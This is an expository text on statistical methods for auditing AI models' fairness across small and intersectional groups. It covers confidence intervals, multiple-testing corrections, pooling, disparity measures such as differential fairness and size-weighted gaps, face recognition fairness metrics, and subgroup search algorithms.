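Microsoft's gender classifier made no errors on the roughly 27 lighter-skinned South African women in *Gender Shades*. With an error rate of zero, the standard error formula also gives zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval is too narrow, because a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 women correctly about 6% of the time.

The simple interval fails because its standard error is based on the measured rate, which can be far from the true rate in a small group. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, using the standard error implied by that possible rate.

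| Errors | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 27 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 38 of 384 | 6.9% to 12.9% | 7.3% to 13.3% |

With 384 people, the choice of interval hardly matters. A more cautious tester can use the exact binomial interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider. For 0 errors in 27 people, it runs from 0% to 12.8%.

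The same fault affects tests of whether a gap is real, many of which divide the gap by its standard error. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains that when measured rates approach 0% or 100%, the estimated standard error shrinks toward zero and this ratio can grow without limit, so a few tiny groups can look like the strongest evidence in the audit.

Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that individual results vary about equally in every group, and estimating that variability from all groups together. On the diabetes data, intervals based on this shared estimate contained the true value about as often as they should, while those based on each group's own variability missed it too often. Other performance measures need other precautions. For example, the *meval* (2025) toolbox switches to a different interval for AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positives above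 negatives, when a group has 50 people or fewer or a perfect score.

### False alarms from testing many groups

When no difference exists, a test at the usual 5% level still finds one in 1 case out of 20. Testing 64 groups with identical true error rates would therefore produce about three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 96%. Comparing every group with every other would produce about 100 false alarms, because 64 groups form 2,016 pairs.

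The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 64 tests, a group's result needs a p-value below about 0.0008, where the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real failures harder to detect. If everyone else has a 10% error rate, a group of 30 people would need seven errors to count as significantly worse in a single one-sided test, but ten after the correction. The group's true error rate might have to be over 30% for the test to have a good chance of detecting the problem.

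The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups.

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m groups and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5% × 1/m, the next with 5% × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flag that group and every group before it.

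Suppose the smallest p-values among 64 groups are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four groups, while Bonferroni flags one. Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice for an exploratory audit, because the harm to a group from a missed failure may far outweigh the extra work from a false flag.

A tester can also set a tolerance, such as 5 points, and test only for gaps larger than that. The tolerance keeps a trivial gap in a very large group from being flagged, but someone has to justify the value chosen. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines such tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

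Testing only the largest gap still leaves the multiple-comparisons problem, because the tester chose that gap after looking at all the others. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* therefore tests every pair of groups and applies a refined version of the Bonferroni correction. It uses Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, so it remains valid for small groups.

### The largest gap grows with the number of groups

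Audits often report the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. This number tends to be too high, even if nobody runs a significance test. For example, if a model has a true error rate of 10% for everyone and the tester divides 5,000 people into equal groups, the measured error rates will usually differ by chance, so the reported difference will be above its true value of zero.

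| Number of groups | People per group | Expected gap between highest and lowest measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 2 points |
| 20 | 250 | 7 points |
| 100 | 50 | 21 points |

The true gap is zero in every row. The measured gap grows because smaller groups give noisier results and more groups give more chances of an extreme result. Even with 50 people in every group, the expected gap would rise from about 10 points for five groups to 21 points for 100.

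Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summaries of group differences they examined, including the gap between best and worst. The bias can mislead a developer deciding what to fix. If a test has 15 age groups and 40 languages, the model may appear to treat languages less equally than age groups only because there are more languages.

Their correction uses the variance of the error rates, which is roughly the average squared distance of the groups from their mean. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so the tester can subtract the second part:

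corrected variance = measured variance − average squared standard error

In the row with 100 groups, the squared standard error is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018. The measured variance will also average 0.0018, so the corrected variance will average zero. If the corrected variance is negative in a particular test, Lum and colleagues report it as zero.

An interval around this result needs a further correction. The bootstrap, a common method, repeatedly draws new samples from the people already in the test set and recalculates the result each time, which adds a second layer of noise. In simulations with 100 groups and equal true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance when only the first layer of noise was subtracted. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers, 99.7% of the intervals did. When true performance differed between equal-sized groups, 67.6% of the intervals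 contained the true variance with the single correction and 94.9% with both.

On census data used to predict income, the uncorrected method showed clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age. The doubly corrected intervals for these differences included zero, so the data were not enough to establish a difference. The model may still have treated the groups unequally.

The correction still relies on standard errors estimated from small groups. In a group of one, the measured error rate is either 0% or 100%, so the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and the correction subtracts nothing. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the census data contain only one person.

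### Collecting more people from small groups

The most direct remedy is to recruit more people from the groups that have too few. This assumes that the tester can find them, that they agree to take part, and that those who take part resemble the rest of the group. If a tester recruits elderly Vietnamese speakers only at a university, the sample may be large enough and still give a wrong estimate of how well the model performs for the whole group.

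Once small groups are over-represented, the plain average over the test set no longer describes the population. The tester can correct it by weighting each person by one divided by their chance of selection, but won't know those chances if the cases came from complaints or volunteers. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated the problem with chatbot responses that users had rated. When they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as others and ignored this in the analysis, the results stayed biased no matter how many responses they added.

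Auditors can also target their sampling during the test. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) considers an auditor who chooses which cases from a pool to put to the model. Such an auditor could use fewer queries on groups whose results are already clear. This saves effort only if the pool contains enough people from the rare groups.

When cases are easy to find but expensive to grade, an automatic grader can help. Suppose the grader estimates a 12% error rate on all 1,000 cases in a group, and human experts check a random 50 and find that the grader understates the rate by 3 points. The combined estimate is 15%. The experts' sample corrects any consistent mistake by the grader, but a correction based on few cases is uncertain.

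### Partial pooling

A tester who cannot get more data can borrow information from other groups. Partial pooling combines a group's measured rate with a prediction based on all the groups:

estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = V / (V + S)

V is the variance of the groups' true rates around their predictions, and S is the squared standard error of the group's measured rate. A small group has a large S and therefore a small weight w on its own result. Suppose the prediction is a 10% error rate, true rates typically differ from it by 4 points, and a group has a measured rate of 30%. With S set to 0.1 × 0.9 / n, the estimates are:

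| People in the group | Weight on its own result | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 23% |
| 500 | 0.90 | 28% |

Statisticians developed this approach for surveys with many respondents overall but few in each district. Kawano and colleagues combined it with automatic grading and tested it on a benchmark and on conversations with deployed systems. Their estimates were more accurate than those based on each category's own data alone. They note that the approach assumes that the measured rates follow a bell curve and that the prediction describes the groups well, and that these assumptions matter most in the smallest groups.

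Social scientists use a related method called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). According to *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (2022), it groups individuals by their combination of social positions, much as education researchers group students by school. Researchers fit one model without the separate effects of the attributes and a second that includes them. Differences between groups that remain in the second model suggest that the attributes interact. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) cites simulations in which some other methods matched MAIHDA's accuracy under certain conditions, but none exceeded it.

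Pooling can hide the group that is most important for an audit to find. Microsoft's classifer had an error rate of 20.8% for 271 darker-skinned women, while the rate predicted from the separate effects of gender and skin type was 7.7%. Under the table's assumptions about V and S, partial pooling would lower the 20.8% to about 18.5%. If the test had included only 27 of these women and measured the same error rate, the pooled estimate would be 12%, and most of the excess over 7.7% would disappear.

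Pooling is most likely to hide a model's failure on a group when the group is small, related groups don't share the failure, and the prediction includes nothing that explains it. Interactions do the most harm under these conditions. Pooling is safer when the failure has a shared cause. If women and darker-skinned people each have high error rates, a prediction that includes both attributes will already be high for darker-skinned women. Testers should therefore publish the measured rate next to the pooled one and treat a large difference as a reason to collect more data.

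### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression is a flexible form of partial pooling. It needs each person's attributes, the correct answer and the model's answer, and it can also use other information that might explain errors, such as a patient's number of hospital visits.

1. Calculate the measured rate for each combined group.
2. Describe each group by its attributes, by its own identity as a combined group, and by averages of the explanatory information. The diabetes data had 42 descriptions of the first two kinds (four races, four age bands, two genders and 32 combinations) and seven explanatory ones.
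3. Fit a regression that predicts the measured rates, giving more weight to groups with smaller standard errors and adding a penalty for large effects.
4. Choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

With no penalty, the regression returns the measured rates unchanged, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same rate. In between, it keeps effects that the data supports and shrinks the others towards zero. The method assumes that the test set is a random sample of the population and that each measured rate is right on average. Each combined group can have its own effect, so the method does not assume that the effects of attributes add up. But a small group's own effect has to be large to avoid being shrunk towards zero.

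Herlihy and colleagues tested each method's accuracy by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drawing 20 samples of 5,000, and comparing the estimates from those samples with the rates in the full data. The model being evaluated predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Two simpler pooling methods performed similarly, so most of the gain seems to come from pooling itself.

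These comparisons average the errors over groups, so a method can do better on average while doing worse for one unusual group. In the speech data, the five recognisers made the most mistakes on Black men and the fewest on white women, and structured regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the mean. That may have removed noise, but it also made the worst-served group look better served. The shift was larger when the researchers counted speakers instead of recordings, because the groups were then smaller.

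### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An ordinary 95% interval accounts for error in only one group. A hospital that wants to declare a model safe for 50 groups needs intervals that are all correct at the same time. Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate such intervals with a bootstrap in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*.

1. Measure how far each group's performance is from a target, such as the overall error rate.
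2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test set, allowing repeats, and measure the groups again.
3. Record the largest change in any group, after scaling the changes so that the noise in tiny groups doesn't swamp the rest.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that the largest change exceeds in only 5% of samples.
5. Use this value to set every group's margin, with wider margins for smaller groups.

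Step 3 uses all the groups together, so the method accounts for overlaps, such as that between women and women under 25. Bonferroni ignores these overlaps and is often more conservative than necessary. The method does not pull one group's result towards another's, so it cannot smooth away a failure. But the margins can become too wide to be useful. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, halving the size of a group that makes up less than 1% of the test set quadruples its margin.

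The guarantee assumes independent cases drawn from the population of interest, and it is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 81% of trials with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600. An auditor with a small test set should treat the stated confidence as optimistic.

Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging problems than for certifying that a group is safe, since a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. They applied this looser standard to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. Earlier researchers had found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than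 white ones. Cherian and Candès traced this gap to younger Black defendants, and flagged nearly every group under 25.

### Tests that adapt to group size

Some audits flag any gap above a fixed limit, whether a group has ten people or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a test that depends on the counts. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, the test uses the ordinary large-sample interval for the gap. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method that starts with all combinations of rates equally plausible, updates them with the data, and simulates the gaps that remain plausible. In both cases, the test reports a disparity if the 95% interval excludes zero. It tests one group at a time, so an audit of many groups still needs a correction for false alarms.

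Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be evidence of a disadvantage. If a model refuses 30% of people, a group of ten needs at least six refusals to show a disadvantage. If it refuses half, the group needs nine. If it refuses 90%, even 34 refusals in a group of 34 would not show one at the 5% level. A tester can do this calculation before collecting data, to avoid running a test that cannot detect a disadvantage.

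They split the COMPAS records into training and test sets in 20 different ways. One small group exceeded a fixed limit of 10 points in roughly half of the splits, while the size-aware test found not enough evidence in every split. On the income data, the size-aware test found a statistically clear gap for a large group, although the gap was below the limit. Such a gap may be real and still too small to matter, so a tester needs to report its size as well as the test result.

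*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on this test by measuring how much of a gap exceeds its margin of error. A 12-point gap with a margin of 5 scores 7, while a 20-point gap with a margin of 25 scores zero. The paper also uses statistical evidence during training, so that a model doesn't lose accuracy by trying to correct gaps that are only noise. However, a score of zero is easy to misread in an audit, because it can mean either that the model serves a group well or that the group is too small to judge.

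### Reporting a group that is too small to judge

Some audits leave out groups below a minimum size. *Same Model, Different People*, for example, requires at least 100 records per group, with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives for error rates. Such a rule prevents unreliable claims, but Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Merging small groups into an "other" category has a similar effect.

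A report can keep a small group and state how uncertain the result is. If a model makes two errors on the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes sample, the entry could read, "The model made two errors on six people (95% interval 10% to 70%), which is too few people to judge its performance." The report should also give the number of actual positives or negatives behind each rate, the smallest gap the test could have detected, and any pooled estimate, labelled as such. "No significant difference" would be a poor summary because readers may think the model works equally well for these women.

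Pass or fail verdicts also need care when their interval includes the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* checked whether fairness verdicts changed when the same models ran with different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the pass mark changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

When a group is too small to test properly, someone still has to decide whether to use the model on it. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules for this decision. The optimist accepts a model unless the data shows it falls short, and the pessimist accepts it only if the data shows it is good enough. Suppose a model is right for 27 of the 30 people in a group, or 90%, and the required accuracy is 85%. The 90% interval they use runs from about 81% to 99%, so the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist does not. With 1,000 people and the same accuracy,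 both would accept it.

The optimist's rule gives a developer a reason not to collect more data, because more data might make a bad result statistically clear. The pessimist's rule encourages data collection, but could keep a useful model from a small group for a long time. It still seems the better default for a cancer screen or a police search, where an error can do serious harm. Until there is enough evidence, a hospital could have a doctor check every result for patients in that group.

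## Summarising differences across many groups in one number

Testing a model on many combined groups can produce dozens of error rates, but a buyer choosing between two products often wants one number. A disparity measure summarises how much performance differs across groups. Every such measure omits some information, and measures that omit different information can rank the same models in opposite orders.

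### Three passport gates

Suppose an airport is choosing between three automatic gates that compare travellers' faces with their passport photos. It tests the gates only on people using their own passports, so a perfect gate would let everyone through.

| Group | Share of travellers | Gate A lets through | Gate B lets through | Gate C lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 50% | 96% | 70% | 94% |
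| Lighter-skinned women | 40% | 92% | 66% | 94% |
| Darker-skinned men | 9% | 88% | 64% | 94% |
| Darker-skinned women | 1% | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 93.5% | 67.7% | 93.5% |

Overall performance doesn't separate A from C. The common disparity measures do, but they disagree about which gate is best.

| Measure | Gate A | Gate B | Gate C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap: highest rate minus lowest | 16 points | 14 points | 49 points | B |
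| Worst-group performance: lowest rate | 80% | 56% | 45% | A |
| Best-to-worst ratio: highest rate divided by lowest | 1.20 | 1.25 | 2.09 | A |
| Differential fairness, counting only travellers let through | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.74 | A |
| Differential fairness, also counting those turned away | 1.61 | 0.38 | 2.22 | B |
| Size-weighted gap | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.005 | C |

The largest gap and the best-to-worst ratio use only two groups, so neither would change if Gate A did worse on darker-skinned men, as long as it still let through at least 80% of them. Worst-group performance uses only one group. A developer can improve this score by helping the group with the worst results, but a gate that let through 80% of every group would score the same as Gate A.

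### Differential fairness

Differential fairness limits the ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, which introduced it, requires the following for every outcome and every pair of groups:

e^(−ε) ≤ (chance of the outcome in one group) / (chance of the outcome in the other) ≤ e^ε

A model's score is the smallest ε that satisfies this, which is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. A score of zero means all groups have the same chances. The idea extends the American "80% rule", which treats a favourable outcome as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% as common in one group as in another. A ratio of exactly 80% corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Gate B is at that limit if the ratio is calculated only for travellers let through.

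The original definition covers unfavourable outcomes too. Gate A lets through 96% of lighter-skinned men and 80% of darker-skinned women, a ratio of 1.2. But it turns away 4% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 5, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) adapted the measure to true and false positive rates. The version for true positive rates compares only how often the model correctly accepts people, so Gate A gets a much better score of 0.18, the logarithm of 1.2.

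The same formula can describe the data a model learns from. In the 1994 American census data that Morina and colleagues used, 30% of white men and 6% of Black women had high incomes, so ε for those two groups is also 1.61. If a model's predictions had an ε of 2.3, the ratio between the groups would be about twice as large as in the data, since e^(2.3 − 1.61) is about 2.

The ratio between two groups' rates is zero or undefined when one of the rates is zero, which is common in small groups. Morina and colleagues handle this by adding small constants to the counts, but this can create gaps between groups that have none. For example, if a tester adds one error and one correct answer to every group, a group with no errors among 10 people has an estimated error rate of 8.3%, about 84 times the 0.1% estimated for a group with no errors among 1,000.

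### Improving the score by harming people

Gate B lets through fewer people than Gate A in every group, by 24 to 26 percentage points, but has the smaller gap. Researchers call this "levelling down". Gate A's score would also improve if it let through only 92% of lighter-skinned men instead of 96%. Its largest gap would fall from 16 points to 12 and its best-to-worst ratio from 1.20 to 1.15, without helping anyone.

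*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two models. One has true positive rates of 50% for its worst-served group and 60% for its best-served group, and the other has 65% and 95%. The second model is better for both groups, but the first counts as fairer under differential fairness (0.18 against 0.38). Maheshwari and colleagues also tested popular methods for making models fairer and found no consistent improvement over a simple baseline. Some methods improved their fairness scores by harming the best-served group, or both groups. Overall accuracy may not reveal this harm, because when there are many combined groups, most people belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served one.

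Ratios are even more misleading for false positive rates, because a higher rate means worse performance. If a model wrongly flags 1% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 2. If it wrongly flags 11% and 12%, the ratio falls to 1.09, so the model looks fairer even though it wrongly flags ten more people per 100 in each group. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by comparing the shares of people the model correctly does not flag. In this example, that ratio rises slightly, from 1.010 to 1.011.

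They also propose a measure that combines the worst group's error rate with the relative difference between the best and worst groups:

score = α × worst error rate + (1 − α) × (1 − best error rate / worst error rate)

Lower scores are better. (The published formula omits the "1 −" before the ratio, but the paper's worked example requires it.) The tester chooses α, between 0 and 1, to decide how much the worst group's own results matter. At α = 0.75, Gate A scores 0.35 and Gate B 0.41, so A is better. At α = 0.25, A scores 0.65 and B 0.35, so B is better. The order changes at about α = 0.67.

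Maheshwari and colleagues suggest setting α to 0.75 when mistakes harm some groups more than others, or when data on disadvantaged groups is unreliable, and to 0.25 when no group is much worse off than the rest. The choice of α makes the tester's priorities visible, but a developer could still pick the value that suits its product.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down became common because it is mathematically convenient, and that neither law nor ethics requires it. Developers should instead raise performance for disadvantaged groups, although this may need new data and is not always possible. The objection to levelling down seems strongest for services like the passport gate, where one traveller getting through doesn't reduce anyone else's chances. Relative differences matter more when people compete. If a hiring screen becomes better at identifying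 qualified men and there are only ten jobs, qualified women may lose out even if their own screening results stay the same.

### Weighting each gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. A model passes if this holds for every group:

share of population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ tolerance

This version compares how often the model predicts "yes" in each group. For false positive rates, each group's weight is the share of the population who belong to the group and are actual negatives.

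With a tolerance of 0.01, Gate C passes and the other two fail. Gate C turns away more than half of darker-skinned women, but they are 1% of travellers, so their gap of 48.5 points becomes 0.005 when weighted by their share of travellers. Gate A fails because of lighter-skinned men, the group it serves best. They are 2.5 points above average, but they make up half of travellers, so their weighted gap is 0.012.

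*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* illustrates the objection with a majority that gets a favourable outcome 80% of the time and a minority that gets it 10% of the time. If the minority is 30% of the population, the weighted gap is 0.147. If it is 1%, the weighted gap falls to 0.007, although minority members' chances have not changed. Differential fairness gives 2.08 in both cases. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as protecting all groups regardless of their size. However, a tester still needs enough people in each group to estimate the ratio.

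### Three tests for a measure

Himmelreich and colleagues set three tests that any measure of intersectional fairness should pass.

1. Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination.
2. Consistent conceptualisation: the formula must apply one idea of fairness throughout, such as equality, without hidden exceptions.
3. Incentive compatibility: the measure must not discourage testers from collecting data or reward predictions that the developer knows are wrong.

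Size weighting fails the test of minimal justice. A group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large before the model fails, and a small enough group has no protection at all. The largest possible gap is 1, which occurs when the model is always right for everyone else and always wrong for the group. If the group is less than 1% of the population, even that gap has a weighted value below 0.01, so no result for the group could make the model fail at a tolerance of 0.01. In a country of 300 million people, such a group could have almost three million members.

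Kearns and colleagues defend weighting each gap by the group's share as necessary for estimation. In a test of 10,000 people, a group making up 1% has 100 members. If its true rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is 5 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's share reduces that error to 0.05 points and shrinks the gap by the same factor. Kearns and colleagues prove that the data needed to estimate every weighted gap at once depends on how complex the collection of groups is, not on the size of the smallest group. This guarantee does not hold for unweighted gaps.

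This is a good reason not to claim certainty about a tiny group, but a weaker reason to pass the model. A tester who cannot measure the model's performance for a group could report the result as unknown, whereas the weighted criterion counts it as a pass.

Weighting gaps by group size can also discourage data collection. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a model that performs at 0.15 for one group and 0.85 overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If testers collect more data from the group until it makes up 20%, the gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper mistakenly gives 0.014). With a tolerance of 0.05, the model would pass before the extra data was added and fail afterwards, even though it treats no one differently than before.

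The corrected figure strengthens their argument, because the problem affects tolerances up to 0.14 rather than 0.014. But the calculation keeps the overall rate at 0.85, even though adding more of the worst-served group would lower it. If performance for everyone else stays the same, the overall rate falls to about 0.72 and the weighted gap is 0.11.

Their experiment is consistent with this. They trained models on growing portions of a small group's data and recalculated the weighted gap each time. The gap rose for every small group on two of the four datasets they describe in detail, and rose at least at first for nearly every small group on the other two. When they instead added data from the whole population, the gap stayed about the same or tended to fall, so the disincentive applies when the extra data comes only from small groups.

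Kearns and colleagues define a group's weight by its share of the population, not of the test set, which partly addresses the incentive problem. A tester who knows that a group is 1% of the population can keep that weight however many of its members take part. The standard would still be lower for small groups.

Molina and Loiseau's measure, unlike their calculation from single-attribute results, permits severe discrimination against a small number of people. Himmelreich and colleagues regard this as an exception to equality, so the measure fails the consistency test, which differential fairness passes. In small samples, the largest measured gap usually overstates the true one, which gives a developer with a fair model a reason to collect more data. But a developer could also reduce the largest gap by dropping the worst-served group from the list or merging it with a better-served group.

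### Presuming adequate performance, or the reverse

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest replacing equality with sufficiency, so that a model is fair if it works well enough for every group. For a group of n people with observed accuracy m, their optimist and pessimist each use one end of an interval:

optimist's limit = m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

pessimist's limit = m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

Suppose a gate lets through 12 of 20 darker-skinned women, or 60%, and the airport requires at least 70%. The gate passes if judged by the upper confidence limit, about 78%, but fails if judged by the lower one, about 42%.

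The required level is the same for every group, and making the best-served group worse cannot improve the result. Someone has to decide what level is good enough, and a gate that meets it for every group could still serve some groups much better than others.

Himmelreich and colleagues score the whole model by taking the lowest limit across all groups. On a dataset of credit applicants, this gave an optimist's score of 94% and a pessimist's score of 12%. The 12% came from a group of two people, divorced or separated men aged 25 or under, for whom average accuracy was 67%. With groups this small, the pessimist's score mostly shows that the test needs more people, and gives a developer little idea of how good the model is.

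Himmelreich and colleagues also checked, in 18 datasets, whether the optimist's rule discourages data collection in practice. The optimist's score tended to rise as the models trained on more data from the group that had set the score. This is only partly reassuring, because they measured accuracy partly on people whose data the models had trained on, which tends to make extra data look more helpful than it would be for new people.

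### Certifying face recognition when measures disagree

A face recogniser that checks identity makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. A single measure therefore has to combine two error rates, one of which can be far larger than the other.

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, examined two ways to do this, using error rates by race and gender from 126 algorithms. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, subtracts rates. The Inequity Rate, from NIST, the US standards agency, divides them. With equal weight on both kinds of error, the formulas are:

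Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − ½ × (largest gap in false matches + largest gap in false non-matches)

Inequity Rate = √(highest-to-lowest ratio of false matches × highest-to-lowest ratio of false non-matches)

Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, and their false non-match rates are 1% and 2%. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, where 1 is perfectly fair, is 0.995. It is based on subtracting one group's rates from the other's, so the hundredfold difference in false matches barely affects it because both rates are tiny. The Inequity Rate, where 1 means no difference, is about 14. It is based on dividing the rates, so the difference in false matches dominates the result.

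Howard and colleagues found both measures hard to interpret at realistic error rates. The Inequity Rate also cannot be calculated if a group has no errors of one kind, which is more likely when testers combine attributes. Howard and colleagues proposed a measure based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It compares all pairs of groups, not only the best and worst, and ranges from 0 for equal rates to 1. With their adjustment for small numbers of groups, the coefficient in the example above is 0.98 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches.

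According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires testers to report differences and ratios between groups in both error rates, but does not prescribe a single number. The standard also recommends using the same threshold (the similarity score above which the software declares a match) for every group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that some researchers instead choose a separate threshold for each group to maximise its accuracy, which makes results look too fair. An airport gate that uses one threshold for all travellers would not achieve those results.

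*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness measures disagree about groups. The index is zero when the measures agree completely, and Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one face recognition model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for another. People were grouped by the first letter of their names, not by demographic traits.

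A more serious problem with the index is that its published formula does not account for high accuracy being good and a high error rate being bad. In Alsayed's sample results, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst, yet the formula gives about 0.9. If all the scales run in the same direction, it gives about 0.02. The sample results are also inconsistent, since a group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% cannot have an accuracy of only 90%. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often measures disagree in practice.

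In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime describes its broader comparison of 19 measures under varied real-world conditions. Fime concludes that different measures can lead to different conclusions and that the right measure depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that Fime and academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

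If the right measure depends on the type of bias, a certifier needs to decide which errors matter before seeing the results. Otherwise a manufacturer could pick whichever measure makes its product look best. The makers of all three invented gates could do this, including the maker of Gate C, which turns away 55% of darker-skinned women. That failure would be hard to miss if the certificate also listed the rate and the number of people tested for each group.

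## Searching for failing groups that nobody listed

A certificate for a passport gate can only cover the groups that someone thought to test. A maker that tests by gender and skin type may never learn that its gate turns away older women who wear glasses. Choosing groups based on a model's intended use makes such omissions less likely, but still relies on guesses about how the model goes wrong. Search methods instead look through combinations of the recorded attributes for those with the worst results.

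Evaluators can check every combination only when there are few attributes. Two genders, five age bands, six skin types and four languages make 240 groups, or 629 if we include groups that specify only some attributes, such as "women over 60". *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses a census dataset with 14 attributes and 13,837 people, which has about 5.8 billion possible groups, or more than 400,000 for each person.

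A search also needs a limit on what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model has an error rate of 100% on the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. Finding that group is no help, so they search only among groups that a simple rule about recorded attributes can define.

### The auditing algorithm

One such rule is a combination of attribute values, such as "Black and female". Another is a linear threshold, which gives each attribute a weight, adds up the results for each person, and includes everyone whose total passes a cut-off. Kearns and colleagues used linear thresholds in their experiments. Their auditing program searches for the group that most violates the size-weighted criterion, in which a group's gap is multiplied by its share of the population. For false positives, it works as follows.

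1. Take only the actual negatives, the people whom the model should not flag.
2. Give each of them a score. If the overall false positive rate is 10%, a flagged person gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and an unflagged person gets 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these scores from the attributes under test.
4. Form a group from everyone whose predicted score is above zero.
5. Repeat with the signs reversed to look for a group with unusually few false positives, and keep whichever group has the larger weighted gap.

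The sum of a group's scores, divided by the number of people in the dataset, equals the size of the violation. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes a group with 100 actual negatives, 30 of whom the model flags. Their scores total 30 × 0.9 − 70 × 0.1 = 20. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.02, which is the group's share (10%) multiplied by its gap (20 points).

Kearns and colleagues also use the auditing program to train fairer models, in a game between two programs called the learner and the auditor.

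1. The learner trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor looks for the worst-treated group, averaging over all the classifiers trained so far.
3. If that group's violation exceeds the tolerance, the learner's objective gains a penalty for it.
4. The learner trains another classifier that balances errors against the penalties.
5. The two programs repeat this, often for thousands of rounds.

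The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision. Two people with identical records can therefore get different answers, which a bank might find hard to explain to someone it has refused.

### Why auditing is hard

Finding the worst group is equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts a label well when no available rule predicts it perfectly. In an audit, the label is the model's own decision. Suppose a model flags half of all people but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Someone who guesses "flagged" for members of the group and "not flagged" for everyone else will be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A group that the model treats differently therefore provides a rule for predicting its decisions, and a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies such a group.

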